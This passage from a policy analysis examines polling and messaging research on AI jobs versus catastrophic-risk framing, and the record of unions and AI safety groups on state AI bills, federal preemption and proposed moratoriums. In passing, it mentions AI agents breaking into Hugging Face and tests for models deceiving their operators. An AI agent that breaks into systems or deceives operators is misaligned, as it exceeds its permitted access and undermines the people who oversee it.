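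Even a strong correlation between job fears and support for limits would be hard to interpret. Poorer people tend to trust institutions less, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that they see AI as another part of a system that doesn't work for them. Someone who distrusts technology companies may expect them to destroy jobs, want the government to restrain them, and agree with nearly any critical statement about AI that a pollster reads out. In that case, talking to this person about jobs wouldn't increase their support for a compute limit.

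### Earlier research on automation and politics

An experiment can get around this problem by giving information to randomly chosen participants and seeing whether their views change. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran such an experiment before ChatGPT existed. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, she told American workers about the effects of automation on employment. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

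One possible reason is that people already blamed something else. The political scientist Diana Mutz found that Americans tended to blame trade for job losses, although many economists think automation destroyed more jobs. Voters who misjudge the cause can still be angry enough to change their vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, which were not known for wanting fewer robots.

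This history gives reason to doubt that anger over automation will turn into demands about automation. But nobody now has to persuade Americans that AI threatens jobs, so Zhang's result might well be different today. Even the same result wouldn't settle the question here, because she asked about welfare, immigration and trade, not whether the government should limit the technology itself.

### Why support is not the same as salience

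Salience is how much an issue affects a voter's choice of candidate, as distinct from the voter's opinion on it. Suppose a voter in Ohio strongly favors safety tests for AI models but chooses between candidates based on grocery prices. Her senator can vote against the tests without losing her vote. If companies that oppose the tests would also fund his opponents if he voted for the tests, he has a good reason to ignore her opinion, even if 80% of his voters share it.

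In mid-2025, respondents to Seismic's survey ranked AI near the bottom of a list of problems, below war, climate change and mental health. In March 2026, Swedes ranked it 15th of 19. Three months later, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). These surveys don't establish a steady rise in concern, because they covered different countries and Public First asked about the future. Still, AI seems to have become a normal political issue since 2025.

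Supporters of the coalition hope that voters will give AI policy higher priority if it is linked to jobs. This depends on how much voters care about unemployment, which varies a good deal. Futurion points out that Swedes ranked unemployment sixth among their country's problems, whereas respondents in Seismic's five countries had ranked it 16th. Where unemployment ranks that low, a message about AI and jobs can add little to the priority voters give AI policy, though it will add more if unemployment rises.

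### Tests of job messages against extinction messages

Two recent studies compared messages about different AI risks by how much they might make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or something similarly permanent. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, so they can't rate everything as very important.

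Jobs came first, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six.

The result is good evidence that a campaigner who has only one sentence should not use it to talk about extinction. It is much weaker evidence that talking about jobs would produce a movement. The scores are relative, so a message could win easily even if none of the messages would move anyone to act. The test also lacked a no-message control group. It did not measure support for any policy, so people who found the jobs message compelling might favor a compute limit, or they might favor a ban on AI at their own workplaces.

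The weapons theme deserves more attention from safety advocates than it usually gets. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The test shows that people find it easier to worry about a terrorist with a virus than about an AI system that takes over, not that they are indifferent to catastrophe.

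Social Change Lab, a British organization that researches social movements, carried out the other study, a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored highest, set at 100 on the study's index, while job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the trial a stronger test than one that only asks people what they might do.

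The two studies had similar results for messages about extinction but different results for messages about jobs. This may be partly because the American study didn't test an environmental message, which did better than the jobs message in the British trial. Losing a job can also be worse for American workers than for British ones, because Americans often lose their health insurance too. Job loss is not necessarily the best issue for getting people to act, and the British trial suggests that a local data center might work better.

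Worry is also a poor predictor of action. In the trial, environmental harms increased people's willingness to act more than AI-enabled warfare did. This counts against a claim in the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*, which report that Social Change Lab found the greatest concern about warfare and infer that warfare is the most likely source of protest.

The American focus groups suggest why fear about jobs might not lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this self-blame from a slow wave of automation, and it appeared before most of the participants had lost anything. A campaign that only tells people their jobs are doomed may lead them to retrain instead of acting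 politically. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design the technology differently.

### Why extinction messages do badly, and whether that could change

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, and tend to cling to their existing views when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the paper says there is no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

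Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for this theory, since millions of people marched against them. The researchers reply that Hiroshima and the Second World War had made that danger easy to picture. That's reasonable, but it implies that extinction messages need not stay weak. The American test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If such incidents keep happening, a message about losing control of AI will sound less like science fiction, and researchers should probably repeat the test.

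Some campaigners credit Seismic with finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Seismic's announcement of the survey doesn't mention this. Seismic collected its five-country data in a single month, June 2025, so the survey cannot show a two-year trend on its own. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two Seismic staff members co-wrote, cites the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60%.

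The claimed fall from 67% to 36% isn't safe to use without matching questions from both years, because a difference in which answers were counted could produce a similar drop. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* surveyed 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025 and found that 85% were at least somewhat concerned about losing human oversight of AI, 58% were very or extremely concerned, and 31% were extremely concerned. Comparing the share who were at least somewhat concerned in one year with the share who were extremely concerned in another would show a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

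### Does talk of extinction distract from jobs?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether the AI safety movement's warnings distract people from the harms AI does now, as many critics say. If they did, safety advocates would hurt their allies' cause by promoting their own. The 10,800 participants, from the United States and Britain, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried considerably more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

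This is probably the most encouraging finding for the coalition in the research. A safety group can tell a union openly that it mainly fears a catastrophe without making union members stop caring about jobs. The finding also shows that messages about catastrophe have some effect, even though they're bad at getting people to act. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

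The experiments measured concern shortly after people read a few headlines, so the finding may not hold for years of campaigning. Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, but safety advocates who join the backlash should worry more about the reverse. A campaign devoted entirely to layoffs might leave its supporters no more worried about catastrophe than before. Leicht's fear of crowding out is a separate concern about Congress's time, not voters' worries.

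### What would show that the coalition can work

The coalition might not need voters to want measures aimed at AI development. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how public anger about many separate AI harms could create general "policy demand", much as worries about dirty air, vanishing species and energy supplies merged into a single environmental agenda. Politicians who had to do something about AI might then adopt testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protections, all of which would also help with catastrophic risks.

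But the paper's main example of this is teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Testing a chatbot before release is an obvious response to those deaths, because the product was defective, but not to layoffs, which can happen because the product works. So the theme that scored highest with Americans may not lead most naturally to safety rules, and messages about children, which came second, might work better. The researchers warn that public pressure could stop at symbolic bans or age limits.

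If safety advocates want to rely on voters, they need evidence that a message about jobs increases support for the measures they care about. An experiment could test this fairly directly by randomly assigning people to read a message about jobs, a message about catastrophe, or something unrelated. Researchers would then ask everyone about the same policies: a compute limit, safety tests before release, extra unemployment pay, and a ban on using AI to replace workers in the respondent's own occupation. If the jobs message raised support for the compute limit compared with the unrelated text, that would be the first real evidence for the coalition.

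Respondents would also have to choose among the four policies. People can support everything in a survey, but a legislature has limited time and a union has limited money. The researchers could ask respondents which policy their representative should work on first, or let them divide a small donation among groups campaigning for each. If people who read about jobs gave nearly everything to unemployment pay, safety advocates would have helped build support for a worthwhile policy that does nothing about catastrophic risk. It would also matter whether workers who had already lost a job to AI chose differently from those who only feared losing one.

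Finally, the researchers would need to contact the same people some weeks later and find out whether they had called anyone, joined anything or changed their vote. None of the experiments described here did all of this, and none compared how job messages and catastrophe messages affected support for the same specific policy. Cost can't be the main obstacle. Social Change Lab budgeted $52,750 for its planned message experiments in two countries, including only $13,175 for recruiting participants.

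## Unions and safety advocates in the fights over AI testing laws and federal preemption

Surveys record what people say they would support, but a union or safety group that backs a bill uses up time and goodwill. Since 2024, American unions and safety advocates have backed a few of each other's bills and fought several attempts to stop states from regulating AI. They have cooperated more than one might expect, though mostly to block measures they opposed, and surprisingly little of this work was about job losses.

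### SB 1047 and the actors' union

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill for which safety advocates sought SAG-AFTRA's help, would have regulated how AI models are developed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm, and outside auditors would have audited them every year.

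None of this would have protected an actor's job, and SAG-AFTRA backed separate bills that year. AB 2602 requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers, according to SAG-AFTRA. The union's chief negotiator called AB 2602 one of its top legislative priorities (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills at the union's headquarters.

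SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate on SB 1047 until the legislature had passed it. On September 9 its lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to urge Newsom to sign it. He argued that people had used AI to make fake nude images of the union's members, and that policymakers had a duty to protect them and the public. This is an odd reason to support SB 1047, which dealt with mass casualties and did nothing about fake images. Some press coverage made the same connection. Crimmins's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* presented it as the third in a series of bills against deepfakes. The actors who signed a separate open letter seem to have understood the bill better, since they told Newsom it was meant to protect everyone, not artists in particular.

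The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include care workers and janitors, also backed SB 1047, but Hollywood unions other than SAG-AFTRA took no position. SAG-AFTRA's support came late and rested on a concern that the bill didn't address. Still, the union risked some goodwill with the governor by asking him to sign SB 1047 while its own two bills were awaiting his signature.

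The bill's other supporters included the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Most of the AI industry opposed it. So did prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, who argued that it could stifle innovation and that Congress was already working on AI. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting.

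### The narrower laws that followed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the most contested parts of SB 1047. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They have to send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law partly covers dangerous models that haven't been released. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it doesn't let California keep a model off the market, and it doesn't require companies to have outsiders test their models.

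Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law. Once the New York law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them.

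In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, a safety group founded by young activists; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power. Economic Security California Action's involvement makes SB 53 the closest thing to a joint project between advocates for AI safety and for economic security, although no union sponsored it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Encode also campaigned for New York's RAISE Act, and the industry later spent campaign money against Alex Bores, the act's author in the State Assembly.

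### The workers' bills

California's unions were working on a different bill in 2025, SB 7, which the state's labor federation sponsored. Supporters called it the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone, and required them to tell workers when they used such software. Newsom vetoed it two weeks after he signed SB 53. He thought the notice rules would burden businesses that used innocuous tools. In September 2026 he signed a narrower ban.

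| Year | Bills on frontier AI | Bills for workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed | AB 2602 and AB 1836 on digital replicas, signed |
| 2025 | SB 53, signed | SB 7 on automated firing and management, vetoed |
| 2026 | | Narrower ban on automated firing, signed |

On both tracks, Newsom rejected a broad bill and later accepted a narrower one. Performers, whose demands were narrow from the start, did best. In October 2025, Newsom signed another law on their likenesses, SB 683, which SAG-AFTRA again praised, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

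A single bill combining the two agendas probably would not have done better, because Newsom's objections to the broad bills were nearly opposite. He faulted SB 1047 for regulating models by their size rather than their use, and SB 7 for regulating too many uses. A combined bill would have given him both reasons to veto it.

Unions and safety groups each appear to have put most of their effort into their own bills. That was probably sensible, since a small safety group with one lobbyist in Sacramento can do far more for SB 53 than for the labor federation's campaign. But a coalition would depend on unions working hard for a testing law and safety groups working equally hard for a labor law, and California offers no real example of that trade.

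The workers' bills also wouldn't have stopped employers from replacing people with AI. SB 7 would have barred an insurer from letting a program decide on its own to fire a clerk, but a manager could still have fired her because a program now did her work.

### The fight over a ten-year ban

In 2025, both kinds of state law came under threat from federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected at once. Its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, written on behalf of 63 unions with 15 million members, called the ban "particularly reckless".

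When the bill reached the Senate, a group of unions sent their own joint letter, dated June 18, which the AFL-CIO (2025) published. The signatories included unions of teachers, musicians, flight attendants and public employees. They called the states "our last line of defense", according to TTD, the AFL-CIO's department for transportation unions.

Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then offered a compromise that cut the ban to five years. In a June 30 letter, the AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that the new text was "dangerously worse than the original version" and that they should simply strike the ban. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

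Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by a former Democratic congressman, also campaigned against the ban. The unions' June letter came from unions alone, so the two camps were working separately at this stage. It's hard to say how much either camp mattered. Attorneys general from 40 states had also urged the Senate to act against the ban, and Blackburn had her own reasons to worry because Tennessee has a law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices.

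Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to House members on November 20 that state work on AI would come "to a screeching halt" if they agreed (Shuler (2025)). The bill's final text, released on December 7, did not include preemption.

### Preemption without a law

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), all the main attempts at preemption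 over the following year relied on the executive branch rather than on legislation.

Pressure can still work. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate, calling HB 286 "unfixable". The bill, sponsored by a Republican, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring, with a weaker one that relies on giving notice. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued over the old law, and no court had yet ruled. But Colorado's politicians had doubts about the law well before the lawsuits, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

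On March 20 the White House published a framework for a national law that would override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) lists exceptions to the framework, including general laws that protect children and consumers, but none for workers. It also describes a bill from Blackburn that combined preemption with benefits for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a list that also leaves out workers. The bill looks like an attempt to win over, one at a time, the groups that had defeated the ten-year ban.

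### Signing each other's letters

By the spring of 2026, unions and AI safety advocates had begun to act together. The clearest evidence is an April letter to Congress, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AFL-CIO's technology institute was one of the letter's four organizers. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, SEIU and the Communications Workers of America, along with the safety advocates Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent.

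The safety groups signed a text about workers that does not mention catastrophe. Its signers ask Congress for national protections that states can build on, with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods".

In June, unions supported safety advocates in turn. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to the leaders of Congress, was signed by SEIU, the Communications Workers, the teachers' union, the screenwriters of the Writers Guild of America West, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. This letter does discuss catastrophe, warning that AI is improving the tools for cyberattacks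 on critical infrastructure and for chemical and biological weapons.

The draft was a good test of the alliance because it offered unions and safety advocates different things. States could still have regulated the use of AI, so most laws that unions cared about were safe on paper, and a union concerned only with its own interests might have ignored the draft. The draft would have preempted California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but safety advocates would have received a stronger national version in exchange, which a group concerned only with its own goals might have accepted. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, and licensed auditors would have checked their compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties for noncompliance could have reached $1 million a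 day.

Unions and safety advocates both opposed the draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said this did not justify overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

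The signatories of the June letter argued that unions should care about a ban on state laws regulating AI development because companies could also use it to challenge laws on how AI is used. For example, a state might prohibit AI products from helping users build bioweapons. A developer can comply reliably only by changing how it trains the model, so its lawyers could argue that the law regulates development. The letter cites a California bill to keep risky chatbots away from children, which critics said would force companies to change their training. An attorney general with a small budget might never bring a case against companies that could raise this defense, because they can afford years of litigation.

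This argument is strong for rules about what a model may produce but much weaker for rules about what an employer may do, since an insurer can stop using software to fire people without anyone retraining a model. So the unions' own laws were in less danger than the letter implies, which makes their decision to sign look a bit more generous. They may also have distrusted any bill the industry liked.

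The letters show coordination, but they don't show that anger over lost jobs drove it. The June letter mentions biased hiring but not layoffs. The April letter mentions the economic stability of working families, but more of it is about discrimination, privacy and the power of employers. At an event that month, Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO's technology institute argued against preemption, citing automated management, lost privacy and the use of AI without workers' consent or compensation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026). Shuler warns that AI could displace millions of workers, but the rules she asks for mostly concern how employers treat the workers they keep, as Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People* (2026) describes. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers,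 95% wanted a human to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay.

### The case for one national rule

AI companies say they cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they may keep to do so. He also worries that states will define AI products differently. In a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he argued that large companies can pay lawyers to handle these problems, but a small one might have to leave a state altogether.

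CCIA's chief economist also estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is unlikely to win over unions, since many of their members fear faster adoption.

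The best reply is that state laws on frontier AI conflict little. CCIA's 131 laws cover AI of every kind, and very few of them regulate how companies build the most capable models. The signatories of Demand Progress' letter say that states deliberately made these laws match. The laws in California and New York do overlap heavily, and Utah's failed bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53. Opponents of preemption also say that Congress can set a national minimum standard for every company and let states add to it. That wouldn't give companies a single set of rules, however, so it answers the safety objection better than the business one.

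The argument for national rules is stronger for catastrophic risk than for work. An engineered virus released in one state would spread to others, and a state agency would struggle to run classified tests of a model's ability to design weapons. How a hospital schedules its nurses is a much more local matter. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would leave catastrophic risks to Washington and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. In November 2026 the National Governors Association proposed a similar division, with states keeping control over how people use AI in areas that states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

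That division may be good policy, but it would be bad for the coalition. It would give safety advocates less reason to help with labor laws in the states, and unions less reason to help with frontier AI in Washington. Shuler already thinks state legislatures are "really where the game is", as she told Mueller in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*.

### Why agreeing on a text is harder

Groups can oppose a bill together for different reasons, as long as each prefers the current situation to the bill. The actors wanted to keep the laws on digital replicas, safety advocates wanted to keep SB 53, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas, a staunch conservative, also called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They didn't need to like each other's laws, because a vote against preemption protected all of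 those laws.

To pass a bill, the members of a coalition have to agree on its text. Suppose a union wants limits on automated management, and a safety group wants outside audits of frontier models. Each would gladly accept a bill with both. But every added section brings new opponents, such as employers who don't care about audits but would fight the limits on management. A sponsor short of votes will be tempted to drop one section, and the group whose section survives then has to choose between supporting a law it wanted and standing by its ally.

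The rules of Congress make this worse. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. In the Senate, 41 votes are usually enough to block a bill.

Within weeks, the draft Great American AI Act was split into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The workforce programs were no longer in the same bill. The new text also narrowed preemption to three subjects (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) and left states free to regulate companies that use AI.

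Many critics of the draft were pleased with the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" and "very much a step in the right direction". Leicht, who has warned safety advocates against building a mass movement, thought it was "actually worth going for". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* collects praise from nine organizations, none of them a union. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, also came to support the bill after the change to preemption, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

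A sponsor's press release is a poor guide to who opposes a bill, and unions may have had no strong view on the FRONTIER Act, since it offers them very little. Safety groups were not unanimous about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill let companies weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model themselves, but credited it for letting the government halt a release.

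More awkwardly for the coalition, some large AI developers can also accept such a bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that disclosure and outside audits were drawing support from both large AI developers and safety advocates. Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53. Safety advocates' most useful partners in passing legislation may therefore be the companies that union leaders call oligarchs, while their partners in blocking it are the unions. A safety group can work with both, but each will notice that it is working with the other.

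A former congressman running again in southern Virginia argues in The New Republic that safety advocates have made a broad coalition harder to build. He thanks them for years of warnings about extinction but says they often stressed it to the exclusion of harms that voters know from their own lives. That isn't true of all of them, since several safety groups had signed the April letter about workers months before he wrote.

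By late 2026 the argument over preemption had moved in the states' favor. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on November 19 Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would override only less protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her revision removes the main reason unions and safety groups had for acting together, and it might lose her the Republican support that made the bill look passable. According to Keith, Fiefia and Butler, who both want strong rules, said in their December debate with Schruers that they did not expect a comprehensive law within a year.

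### Two bills from Josh Hawley

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and prominent AI populist, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill addresses fears about both job losses and catastrophic risk. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models, and those who released a model without doing so could face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The program would look for signs that humans could lose control of a model or that an adversary could turn it into a weapon. The bill also lists serious damage to "healthy labor markets" among the dangers.

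The bill seems to combine safety and jobs in the way the coalition needs, but its testing is less practical for jobs. Testers can test in a laboratory whether a model deceives its operators or helps with a virus. They can also measure how many of a claims clerk's tasks it performs well. But whether it damages the labor market depends on how thousands of employers use it, which nobody can observe before release. The bill also requires developers only to take part in the testing, not to pass it, so a model that looked certain to replace every claims clerk in the country could still go on sale. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and any protection for workers would have to come from that plan.

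Hawley's other bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, deals only with work. He and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in November 2025. It would have the Department of Labor collect and publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining tied to AI automation. The unions and safety groups behind the April letter praised bills that would improve labor market data, but didn't name this one. Unions and safety advocates should both find it easy to support, because it would only gather information and wouldn't require either to give anything up.

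Better data might also help safety advocates indirectly, because it is currently very hard to show that any particular person lost a job to AI. But the data would be only as accurate as employers' answers. Some firms already blame AI for unrelated layoffs, and a firm that hires fewer graduates may not know how much AI had to do with it.

Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Hawley will be in the minority after that, but each bill has a Democratic co-author, and a sponsor could easily reintroduce them.

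## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt AI data centers

Hawley's testing bill mentions labor markets only as one of the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have made the clearest attempt to address jobs and catastrophic risk in one bill. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the sharing of wealth. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development that would give democracy "a chance to catch up".

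### What the bill would stop

The bill counts a site as an AI data center if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts, whatever it is used for, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. High-power racks and liquid cooling usually indicate AI work, because closely packed AI chips give off so much heat that air can barely cool them.

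The bill's threshold is 20 megawatts, enough to supply roughly 16,000 American homes. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), so the threshold is low enough to include fairly small sites. It could also include a weather service's supercomputer, so the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has reason to warn that a moratorium would affect more than AI.

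The bill would bar companies from starting new data centers and make them stop work on half-built ones. Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. Replacing old chips with faster ones probably counts as an upgrade, because the bill's definition of a data center includes its server racks. But a court might disagree, which would let owners keep adding computing power inside existing buildings by swapping chips.

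The halt would cover data centers that run models as well as those that train them, so it would do more for the insurance clerk than a cap on training runs. If demand for AI keeps growing while the number of chips doesn't, her employer's model should become more expensive to run. This may not save her job, since the model would probably cost far less than her salary even if its price doubled. But it would slow automation a little across the economy, and few other measures restrain both the training and the use of AI.

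The bill's enforcement looks weak. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. The reports would have to cover water, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and several other subjects, but not the number of chips at each site or the models developers train there. Inspectors would need to count chips to enforce a compute limit, but the bill doesn't instruct them to. It also sets no fine for building illegally, though the Secretary could make future permits depend on compliance.

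### What Congress would have to pass first

The bill starts with findings, which would have no direct legal effect but show why its sponsors want it. One list quotes billionaires and company leaders on what AI will do, and six of its ten entries are about work. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, for instance, expected AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The list also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

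A separate list of calls for regulation or a pause quotes the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That letter had already combined the two fears, asking whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. The list also cites a call by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

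To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet eight conditions and explicitly end the moratorium.

| What the new laws would have to ensure | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | Catastrophic risk |
| Policies are in place to prevent job displacement by AI | Jobs |
| The public shares in AI companies' wealth | Jobs |
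| New data centers create union jobs with prevailing wages | Jobs |
| New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills | Neither |
| New data centers don't harm the climate or the environment | Neither |
| Local communities can approve or reject a data center | Neither |
| New data centers receive no government subsidies | Neither |

The federal approval requirement is the only part of the bill that deals with catastrophic risk. Regulators would have to check that a product is safe and effective and doesn't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". On paper, this goes well beyond California's SB 53 or Hawley's testing bill, because the government could refuse approval. But the requirement covers only products that companies release, so a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research would not need approval.

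Of the three conditions on jobs, preventing displacement would let a clerk keep her job, a share of the wealth would pay her something after she lost it, and the rule on union jobs would help the electricians who wire the data center but not her. Community consent could limit computing power indirectly if enough towns refused data centers, but towns mostly object to noise, water use and electricity prices, so their refusals would have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

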